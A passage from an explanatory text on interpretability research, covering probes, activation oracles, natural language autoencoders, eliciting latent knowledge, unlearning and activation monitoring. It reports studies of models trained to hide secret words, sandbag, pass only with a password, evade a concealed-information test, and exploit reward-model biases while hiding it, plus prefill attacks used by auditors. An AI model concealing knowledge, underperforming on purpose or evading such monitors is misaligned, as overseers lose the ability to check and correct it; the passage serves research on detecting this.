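Descriptions can also mislead by omission. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", as in the earlier test of oracles. They then trained oracles on these models' activations. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model might be expected to become a specialist in reading it, but it became worse. These are the results for the models trained only on the hinting game:

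| The oracle was trained on activations from | Exact word recovered | Word or close associate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Each oracle's blind spot was specific to its own word. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the "leaf" oracle assigned a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The information still reached the oracle, since a linear probe on its late layers could usually identify the missing word. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word.

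All the oracles were trained on the same questions, which had nothing to do with the secret words. The oracle probably learned to ignore a word that was present in nearly every activation and never helped with an answer. The experiment covered one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse to discuss the secret.

An NLA could omit a constant trait for a related reason. If every activation in the training data contains the same component, the reconstructor can learn to add it each time, so mentioning it doesn't improve the reconstruction. NLAs also miss information at other layers. For six secret words in Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the NLA named the word more reliably from an earlier layer's activation than from an activation at the layer it was trained on. So if a description doesn't mention a secret or a motive, that is weak evidence that the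 model has none.

### Testing a single sentence

A high reconstruction score is strong evidence of which activation a description came from, and a theme that recurs over several tokens is fair evidence of what the text is about. Neither is much evidence that a particular sentence in the description is true, such as "the model takes the user for a child" in a description of the homework message. The message's wording would make that sentence likely to appear even if the model had not concluded that the user was a child.

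To test whether a description draws on the activations or only on the text, a researcher needs cases where the text is the same but the activations differ. Denamganaï suggests creating them by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations as the model runs. The researcher could take messages with no clue to age, steer half of the runs towards "child" and half towards "adult", and confirm from the model's replies that the steering worked. Someone who saw only the messages would have to guess which way each run was steered.

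The value of the sentence depends on how often it appears in each group:

strength of evidence = (rate when the state is "child") / (rate when the state is "adult")

If the sentence appeared in 60 percent of descriptions of "child" states and 20 percent of the others, the ratio would be 3. A researcher who had thought the two states equally likely should then be 75 percent confident that a description containing the sentence came from a "child" state. If the sentence appeared in 60 percent of both, it would not help the researcher tell them apart, however high the FVE. Steering can produce activations that don't normally occur, so the researcher should repeat the test on models that acquired the belief through training.

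Such a ratio measures how reliable sentences of this kind are, but any one of them may still be wrong. To check a single sentence, Šekrst and Geld favour intervention, where a researcher changes the state the sentence describes and sees whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the sentence is true. For example, if the model's activations really represent the user as a child, shifting that representation towards "adult" should make the model's next explanation of 27 + 31 sound more grown-up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a few examples this way by steering the model with edited descriptions.

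## Whether the model uses the information it retains

An activation can contain information that has no effect on the model's answer. The injectivity theorem implies that the second exclamation mark in the homework message almost certainly leaves a trace in the final vector, but that trace may never change any output. A guess that the user is a child may not affect the reply "58", but it could affect a later explanation of the sum. The numbers 27 and 31 do determine the reply. A probe might detect information equally well whether it is left over from the input, kept for later tokens or used in the current answer.

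### Two histories with the same next-token odds

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains why it is useful for a language model to store more than its prediction of the next token, even though training scores it only on that prediction. One of the paper's examples is a sequence that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit.

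Suppose an observer starts reading this sequence at an unknown point. If the first two digits are "01", they must be the fixed pair, so the random digit comes next. If they are "10", two explanations are equally likely. Either the 0 was the random digit and the fixed 0 comes next, or the 1 was the random digit and the fixed 1 comes next.

| Digits seen | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after it is 0 |
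|---|---|---|
| 01 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% |

An observer who kept only the odds for the next digit could not tell these histories apart, and would predict the digit after that less accurately. To predict well, the observer needs a belief state, which is a probability for each point the sequence might have reached in its cycle. After "01", the observer is certain of the point, but after "10", two points are equally likely.

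Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on other artificial sequences, then used linear regression to predict an ideal observer's belief state from the residual stream. In one sequence, two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token odds. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states closely followed distances between the belief states themselves, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with only 0.31 for differences in next-token odds.

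Regression recovered these belief states from all the layers together, but not from any single layer, including the last. Before applying the unembedding matrix, the transformer had apparently dropped distinctions that made no difference to the next token. This is one reason a probe on earlier layers can find information that is missing from the output probabilities.

These sequences had at most three different tokens and five hidden states. Ordinary language would need more states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a language model could at best hold a compressed version. Shai and colleagues also point out that they showed that the transformers represent belief states but did not test whether the transformers compute with them.

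### Looking back instead of carrying everything forward

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, prove that next-token training does not guarantee a belief state in the vector from which the model predicts. Their proof uses a language with only two sentences, ACA and BCB, which are equally likely. A predictor could use these vectors:

| Text so far | Vector | Prediction |
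|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| AC | (1, −1) | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B |

This predictor does as well as any predictor can, because only the first letter is uncertain. But its vector after the first letter is the same for both sentences, so nobody could work out the last letter from that vector.

The predictor still gets the last letter right because its vector at the C depends on the whole text so far. In a transformer, attention can supply the missing letter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) explains that attention can look up earlier tokens when a prediction depends on them, so training does not force each position to hold a full summary of the past. A recurrent network, which passes a single running state from token to token, would have to keep the letter in that state.

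The theorem is compatible with the experiments of Shai and colleagues. It concerns only the vector that enters the output layer, whereas they recovered the 36 belief states from all the layers together. The theorem also shows only that such a predictor can exist. By the injectivity theorem, a real transformer would almost certainly give A and B slightly different final vectors, but predicting C does not require the difference to be large enough to read.

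Incomplete summaries occur in practice. Hu and colleagues trained small transformers to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. Probes could recover only part of the path from the state of a model given ordinary next-token training, but all of it from a model also trained to predict backwards from the end. The ordinary model had learned to choose a branch at random, so it had probably never worked out the path.

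In the homework example, the model does not need to infer age from "teacher" and "homework" until someone asks about it. A probe's failure to find age at the question mark is therefore weak evidence about what the model could answer later.

### Changing an activation to test its use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that later layers may never use a property that a probe can detect. To find out whether they do, researchers steer the model or delete a direction from an activation, then check whether the output changes.

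*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares what a probe reads with what drives a model's choice between "True" and "False". The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned components. Removing the components that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the answer much more often than removing the same number of random ones. Removing components that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour, so part of what a probe reads can be irrelevant to the answer.

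If a deletion doesn't change a model's behaviour, the information may have survived it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested this by deleting the direction that a probe had found, then training a new probe on the altered activations. Probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion in one model, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another. The information was still available in other directions, so unchanged behaviour would not have shown that the model did not need it.

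The same study found that the layer where a probe performs best is a poor indicator of where the model uses the information. In every pretrained model tested, probes performed best several layers above the layer where deleting the information did the most damage.

### Steering with edited descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used interventions to test descriptions written by their natural language autoencoders (NLAs), in which a reconstructor turns each description back into an activation. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model started the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit.

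The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two vectors. The difference between them, Δ, gave the direction of the edit, which the researchers added to the real activation h at the line break:

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

When α, the strength of the change, was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat".

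Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. It may have failed on Opus because the plan is spread over several tokens or matters more at another layer, or because the reconstruction was too inaccurate.

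Because the edited description contains the word "mouse", the added vector might make the model more likely to write that word whether or not it had planned a rhyme. The researchers avoided this problem in another experiment, where they asked Opus for a random odd number but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward.

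The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula, then used the edited descriptions to steer the model at that token alone. The model always answered with a number, and it gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit did not specify a number or whether it should be odd, so this is better evidence that the model was using information about the reward.

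This result is weaker evidence that the model now represented even numbers as penalised. The user had asked for an odd number, so a vector that only weakened the model's representation of the reward would have had the same effect. The original behaviour also varied with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and it did not seem to recur when the researchers used the public version of the model.

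In another case, information the model computed early affected an answer it gave much later. Opus received a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces how components influence the output supported this. The final answer drew on both numbers, but more strongly on the earlier one.

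### Errors that probes detect and steering does not correct

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could fix a model's wrong answers by moving its activations towards those that accompany right answers. They asked seven models, with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions and trained probes on the activations to separate right from wrong answers. The best probes had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.73. The researchers then added the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to the activation just before the answer, at six strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

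The probes revealed little that the outputs lacked. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better than the probe did. For the largest, Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was 0.75 for the answer probability and 0.67 for the probe.

Steering could have failed even if the models use the information that the probes detect. The probes may detect only uncertainty, and raising a model's confidence cannot supply a name that it has not stored. Even if the model has stored the answers, a single direction shared by all 500 questions cannot specify a different name for each.

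The intervention may also have been too weak or applied in the wrong place. Roy and colleagues changed one position at a time and acknowledge that broader interventions might work. They counted only corrected answers, so steering may have left most answers unchanged. They cite an earlier method, inference-time intervention, which steers activations towards truth to improve factual accuracy.

Two other studies found a similar gap. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected that an earlier value in a chain of reasoning was corrupted. Removing that value cut the share of cases the probes flagged from 96–100 percent to 32–39 percent, but accuracy did not rise in proportion. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), probes on a clinical task were nearly perfect, but the best of four correction methods brought no net gain at its standard strength. At high strength, it corrected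 fewer than a quarter of the errors the model had missed.

### Settling on an answer before writing it

The information a model keeps can include a preference for an answer that it has not yet written. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write several lines before giving its verdict. At each token, the researchers calculated how likely the model was to continue with a yes or a no verdict:

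δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

They counted the model as committed once δ favoured the eventual answer by at least 2, a probability of about 88 percent, and stayed on that side until the verdict. In the four main versions of the task, the average commitment came 17 to 31 tokens before a reader could tell the answer from the text.

The preference matches the answer the model will give, even when that answer is wrong. In a version that asked which of two sums was larger, the model was right 84 percent of the time. In eight of its wrong responses, it had committed to the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before giving it.

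The lead depends partly on how much text the prompt requires before the verdict, and it was shorter in a stricter repeat of the experiment. It can be measured only in hindsight, because nobody can tell at the time whether the preference will switch again. An early commitment therefore does not show that the rest of the written reasoning had no effect.

The text doesn't show this preference, but Zhang and colleagues calculated it from the output probabilities. Linear probes could also predict δ from the activations, with correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96 when the training and test prompts had the same form. When the researchers tested probes on a differently worded prompt, the correlation fell to about 0.4. A direction that represents the answer in one prompt may therefore be the wrong one to change in another.

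In a small pilot, Zhang and colleagues steered the activations to change δ. The preference moved slightly, but the final answer rarely changed. This kind of test could underestimate how much a model uses the preference, because the model may be able to restore it using earlier tokens when researchers change it in only one place.

### What a model can report

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic studied which internal information a model can put into words. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's activity is available to many processes at once, including speech.

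Their method, the Jacobian lens, is designed to find directions that make a model more likely to output a particular word, now or later. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in an activation affects the final vectors at that position and later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to capture a general tendency to output the word rather than the word's role in one sentence. Combining the average with the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

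To see how much of a concept these directions capture, the researchers split each of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activation vectors for concepts such as sports and animals into two parts. The part made of a few lens directions accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. The researchers then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped one part of its choice's vector for the same part of another item's. Swapping the lens part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the rest.

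This test favours the lens part in two ways. The researchers chose its directions for their effect on words, and they scaled both parts to the same size, although the lens part is normally much smaller. The comparison therefore shows which part has more influence for a change of equal size, but not how much each contributes in ordinary use.

The same directions also affected reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8 without writing "spider". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the answer became 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected answer 70 percent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

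#### The same word, used in some tasks and not in others

The clearest separation between detecting information and using it comes from passages in Spanish that never name their language. The lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often in four tasks, but swapping it for "French" had different effects:

| Task | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | The answer changes from Spanish to French |
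| Name a famous author in that language | The answer changes from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | The model still writes fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | The model still notices an inserted French sentence |

Results were similar for eight passages. A probe for the word "Spanish" would have succeeded in all four tasks but could not have predicted which answers depended on it.

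The model must still have used some information about the language to continue in Spanish, apparently from a representation that the swap did not change. The researchers found the same with line lengths. When the model continued a text with lines of about 46 characters, it broke its lines in roughly the right place, although the lens showed no numbers and swapping numbers had no effect. When they asked the model for the line length, numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

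The model seems able to report only a small part of an activation in this way. About 25 lens directions were typically active at once, and they explained at most 10 percent of the variance. Suppressing the most active directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero at the heaviest setting, but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice tests or judgements of sentiment. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it may miss other information that the model can report.

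### What would settle whether the model uses it

A probe result alone shows only that a probe of a given capacity can extract some information from a given layer and position. Even a nearly perfect score may be little better than a prediction made from the prompt alone. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), probes predicted whether an AI agent would ask its user a question or act immediately, with an AUC of about 1.0. A baseline that saw only the prompt reached 0.93 to 0.99 on a Qwen model. The study therefore treats the results that hold up under an intervention as its finding.

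The best evidence that a model uses a fact it retains is that changing the fact in its activations changes several answers to match. In the workspace study, the researchers replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. Such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Random changes of the same size should not have this effect, and the altered activations should stay within the range seen in normal use.

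Showing that a model does not use some information is harder. Researchers would have to remove it from every layer and position that could affect the answer, confirm that newly trained probes can no longer find it, and then see no change in behaviour. They would also need a question whose answer should depend on the information. Changing the model's guess about the user's age should not alter its answer to 27 + 31, so an unchanged answer would not show whether the guess affects how the model explains the sum.

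## What this means for eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows, even when the people asking cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), using a story about a vault.

An AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond by running machinery that the owner doesn't understand. The owner watches the room through a camera. The system's predictor takes a possible plan and predicts what the camera will show. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief swap it for a fake or make the camera show a false picture.

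To predict the video correctly, the predictor must account for the swap or the false picture, so its activations should contain that information. The problem is to train another component, the reporter, to read the activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

### Two reporters with the same training score

People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could both pass this training:

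- The direct translator puts the predictor's own picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
- The human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

| Case | Diamond in the vault? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
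|---|---|---|---|
| A trap stops the thief on camera | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The thief walks out with the diamond on camera | No | "No" | "No" |
| The thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | No | "No" | "No" |
| The thief leaves a perfect fake | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters differ only in the last row, which people would label wrongly or leave out. They score the same on the other rows, so training on those rows doesn't favour the translator. If some labels are wrong, training favours the simulator. Suppose 2 of 1,000 labels are wrong because the video misled the labeller. The simulator reproduces both mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while the translator matches 998.

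Christiano and colleagues claim only that nobody can rule out training producing the simulator. They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible way it could fail. They also doubt that extra cameras are a safe solution, since a capable enough system could find plans that fool those too.

A reporter can succeed only if the activations retain the information that the diamond is gone. But they also retain everything the human simulator needs, so retention doesn't determine which kind of reporter results from training. The probes for a user's age had the same problem on a small scale, since their scores could not show whether the probes read the model's conclusion or only the obvious clues in the text.

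### Secrets planted by researchers

Researchers can test elicitation methods by training a model to keep a secret that they have chosen. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of secret-keeping model, two of which appeared earlier in the tests of activation oracles:

| Secret | Where the model got it | How it shows in the replies |
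|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | 300 training conversations of hints that never contain the word | The model hints at the word |
| An instruction in base64 | The prompt | The model follows the instruction |
| The user's gender | 500 training questions, with answers that all suit one gender | The model's advice suits that gender |

The researchers also trained the models to keep these secrets when asked directly. A smaller language model, acting as auditor, received the results of one elicitation technique and had to guess the secret. It had one guess at the word and five at the instruction, and it chose between two options for gender.

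Techniques that used activations consistently helped the auditor. One was the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer to see which tokens the model favours there. Another used a sparse autoencoder to split activations into learned components. But black-box techniques, which only send text to the model and read its replies, did best for all three secrets. The most effective were prefill attacks, where the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, and user persona sampling, where the model writes the user's side of the conversation. Someone who saw only text could therefore recover these secrets, like the facts that Calderon and colleagues recovered by letting models reason.

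Techniques that use activations assume that a model must represent a secret in order to act on it. This is reasonable when the model is giving hints about "gold", but a model could decline to answer a question about the user's gender just by recognising the topic, without retrieving the gender. Cywiński and colleagues show one example, picked for clarity, in which the activations contained strong signs of "female" while the model denied knowing the user's gender. Auditors can't rely on the secret being active during a refusal, so it is better to examine activations on questions whose answers depend on the secret.

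#### Oracles and differences between models

On the same three secrets, the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues did better than every earlier technique that used activations. They beat the best of these by 7 percentage points on the base64 instruction. They also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secrets. Each oracle needed only one question, while the earlier techniques used hand-tuned procedures of up to four steps.

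An auditor who also has the model from before it learned the secret can subtract one model's activations from the other's on the same prompt. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave such differences to NLAs, the verbalizers trained by reconstruction. They tested 20 secret words in each of four models, using neutral prompts that never mentioned a secret. For most words, the description at one or more prompt positions included the secret.

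The best positions came before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user asks. Reading these positions avoids the problem with refusals, because the auditor doesn't have to ask the model anything. When the NLAs read one model, their output rarely included another model's secret, except for a few common words such as "book", which appeared for every model.

Further training on differences from other secret-keeping models helped the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B much more than the one for Gemma-3-12B. On seven words the NLAs had not trained on, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.9 to 10.0 percent for Gemma-3-12B.

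Some of this success may depend on how the researchers planted the secrets. Cywiński and colleagues warn that training on a few narrow examples can leave artificial traces in a model's activations, which would make these techniques look better than they are. To reduce the problem, they added at least ten times as much unrelated chat to two of their training sets. Knowledge that a model picks up gradually from ordinary text may make a much smaller difference to its activations, and there is usually no earlier copy of the model without that knowledge to compare it with.

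### Telling hiding from not knowing

A model that hides an answer and a model that never had it can give the same wrong reply. Police face a similar problem with suspects and can use the Concealed Information Test. The examiner shows the suspect a true detail of the crime among plausible decoys and measures whether the suspect reacts more strongly to the true one.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted the test to activations. The model reads a multiple-choice question, and the method records the activation x at the last token of each option. It also needs a set of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. From these it computes a recognition direction:

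w = average of (x for the right option − mean x for the wrong options)

For a new question, each option's score is w · x, and the highest-scoring option is the one the activations seem to mark as correct. Suppose options A to D score 0.3, 0.4, 1.6 and 0.2, and the model answers B. The gap between the top score and the score of the model's answer is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, which suggests that the model encodes C as the correct answer but doesn't output it. If the activations held no information about the answer, the scores would tend to be close together, so the gap would be small.

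The table shows how often the method picked the right option. Guessing gives 25 percent.

| Model | Questions under test | Questions the model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to deceive | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| Gemma 2 trained to underperform | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 that needs a password to answer properly | 93% | about 30% |
| Gemma 2 after unlearning | 39% | 35% |

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget chosen facts. Before unlearning, the method picked the right option on 85 percent of questions of the same kind. On this evidence, the test distinguishes models that won't answer from models that can't.

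The test is less reliable on individual questions. For the model trained to underperform, the gap separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.718, compared with 0.645 for a detector that used only the model's outputs. For the password-locked model, the AUCs were 0.892 and 0.845. Activations helped most when a model gave its false answers confidently. When it gave them with low confidence, the output probabilities already revealed much of the concealment.

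Dingeto's control experiments include a real case of a reporter that learned the wrong rule. On questions with two options, a probe trained on a lying model was 98.5 percent accurate, but it had learned to detect which answer the model was about to give and choose the other one. When Dingeto trained the probe on honest answers and tested it on lies, its accuracy fell to chance. The recognition direction still worked under the same change, so it doesn't depend on that rule.

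The signal is strongest in the middle of the network. In Gemma 2 it peaked at layer 24 of 43, then fell towards the level for unknown questions near the top. An auditor who read only the last layers could conclude that the model lacked the answer. Steering gave some evidence that the model uses this direction. Adding it to a wrong option made the model choose that option 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions.

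The test works only on models that haven't been trained to evade it. Dingeto trained one model to underperform and also to suppress its recognition signal. When given its trigger, the model could still answer 71 percent of questions correctly, but without the trigger its reading fell to the level of a model that didn't know the answers. A low reading is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the answer if the model could have learned to evade the test. The test also needs a list of candidate answers, and it can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had.

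### Facts that survive unlearning

Developers use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to hack, and usually judge it by whether the model still answers questions on the subject. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes a stricter test that Anthropic published on 25 November 2026. The test covered 23 unlearned models and 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

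Some of the models scored close to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the full text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. The output probabilities were enough to find this knowledge without examining the activations.

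The researchers used activations to work out how the right answers were suppressed. In some models, text about cybersecurity set off a disturbance that interfered with the rest of the computation. For two unlearning methods, removing a single direction from the activations made the right answer rank first 72–84 percent of the time, up from 32–47 percent. In other models, the right answer seemed to form partway through the network, and later layers pushed it down. In several models, restoring a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the missing answers.

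*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which models that passed standard tests of forgetting did worse when researchers changed the questions. One theoretical explanation, from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), is that training can make the part of the model that produces the output insensitive to a fact while the layers below still encode it.

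#### When the probes find nothing

Dingeto's results seem to conflict with this, since after unlearning, recognition fell almost to the level for unknown questions. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) helps explain the difference by testing the measurement tools on models whose contents are known. Kaleem trained two small models on the birthplaces of invented people, then applied unlearning to 48 of those birthplaces in each model. One set of comparison models never learned the 48 birthplaces. In another set, unlearning could change only the upper layers, so the facts were certain to remain in the lower ones.

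Asking these comparison models questions did not distinguish them, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.58, but probes did. So did relearning, which measures how fast a model improves on some of the forgotten people after training on others. Both tools therefore seemed reliable, but they gave different results on real unlearning methods. On the larger model, Qwen3-0.6B, probes found the right city for 10 to 17 percent of the forgotten people, compared with 10 percent in a model that had never learned them. Yet the unlearned models relearned faster than that model, and for one method, RMU, relearning distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. Nobody can infer one invented person's birthplace from another's, so the unlearned models must have kept something that probes could not read.

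Dingeto's Gemma 2 was also unlearned with RMU. Its low reading shows only that a linear reader can't find the answer, not that the knowledge is gone. Dingeto raises the same caveat about relearning.

The output probabilities gave a clue that was easier to obtain. A model that never learned where someone was born should have no tendency to rank the true city below the others, but every model that had undergone unlearning gave it an unusually low probability. For RMU, the average difference was 8 natural-log units, which makes the true city about 3,000 times less likely than in the model that had never learned it. General damage from unlearning explains only part of the drop.

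This clue requires a model that never learned the facts, which is easy to train when the facts are about invented people and the network is small. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Ignorance* that for real knowledge, someone would have to train a large model from scratch on data that leaves out the subject, so in practice there is "no true oracle". They instead compared questions about Harry Potter, which most models know, with questions about invented authors.

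For each question, the researchers took the model's activation and subtracted the activation for a version without the names. In all ten models they tested, these differences pointed in more consistent directions for Harry Potter questions than for questions about various people. But the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world, so some of the consistency may come from the choice of questions. After unlearning, examples in the prompt tended to recover less of the knowledge when the differences were more scattered, with a moderate correlation of about −0.5.

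### An audit for a hidden objective

In a more ambitious test, auditors try to find out why a model behaves as it does. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, then had teams who didn't know the goal investigate the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of this model to test NLAs.

The model had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study. According to the documents, reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent, also a language model, had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

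With an NLA, the agent could find the hidden goal without seeing any of the data that produced it. In a typical success, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of the activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that linked them. According to a post on DEV Community, a blogging site, 12 to 15 percent of audits found the goal with NLAs and under 3 percent did without them.

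The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way up mentioned particular biases but never reward models, so an auditor who had only those NLAs would have found the biases but not the reason for them.

Like any NLA, this one began as a copy of the model it read, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from the Oxford documents. When its descriptions named the study, the name could have come from the verbalizer's own weights instead of the activation. Either source shows that the model had learned about the study, so the distinction hardly matters for this audit, but it does matter for the stronger claim that the model was thinking about reward models when it added the chocolate.

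### Knowledge that nobody can check

In all these tests, the experimenters knew the secret word, the right option, the birthplace or the hidden goal, and they used that knowledge to build the tools as well as to grade them. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each kind of secret and kept the one that worked better on validation prompts. Dingeto used right answers to find the recognition direction and choose the layer. As few as ten questions were enough. Another version found a similar direction without labels, but still needed labels to select it from several candidates.

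Burns and colleagues' method uses no labels. Dingeto cites later work by Farquhar and colleagues that questions whether such methods find knowledge or only the most prominent feature of the text. The alternative is to train on questions people can check and trust the result on questions they can't, but this strategy fails against the human simulator.

The planted secrets were also easy to express, because "gold", "female" and "Paris" are words that people and models share. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. A system might represent a theft as a pattern in billions of coordinates, with no single element that means "stolen". A tool's success at naming a secret word from activations is therefore weak evidence that it could translate such a pattern. The warm start also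 teaches NLAs to imitate summaries of the text, so an NLA could behave like the human simulator when the text misleads its readers.

Researchers could test for the human simulator by showing labellers only part of the evidence, training the reporter only on cases the labellers judged correctly, and then testing it on cases where the partial evidence fooled them. On those cases, a perfect direct translator would always report the truth, and a perfect human simulator never would. Mallen and colleagues did something similar when they recovered correct answers from models trained to make errors in certain contexts. A good score would still leave some doubt, because a plan that fools everyone may differ from one that fools a labeller who sees only part of the evidence.

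People can sometimes check a tool's report against evidence that the report helped them find. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not know why. NLA descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to the training data, where they confirmed the answer by finding prompts that someone had translated into English alongside replies still in the original language. If a report leads to no such evidence, people can judge it only by how often the tool has been right about things they could check.

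## What this means for monitoring activations

Unlike an audit, which examines one model closely and often before its release, a monitor checks what a model does in everyday use. It raises an alert when something looks wrong, preferably in time to stop it. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The typical monitor is another language model that reads the first model's actions and written reasoning, and activations could give it more evidence.

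### What a text monitor would miss

A company that runs a model usually has the prompt, the written reasoning, the actions and the answer. Reading the activations as well can catch more problems only if they contain information the model derived that a monitor reading all that text would miss. In the homework example, a text monitor could also guess that the user is a child. But if the model had instead concluded that researchers wrote the message to test it, and still answered "58", the text might contain no sign of that conclusion.

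The value of an activation monitor depends on how many bad transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did) it catches that a text monitor misses. Suppose a text monitor catches 80 of 100 bad transcripts. One probe catches 85, including the same 80. Another catches only 50, but 15 of them are among the 20 that the text monitor missed. Adding the first probe to the text monitor raises the total to 85, while adding the second raises it to 95. A fair comparison also has to hold the number of false alarms constant, because the text monitor would catch more bad transcripts on its own if its operators lowered its alert threshold.

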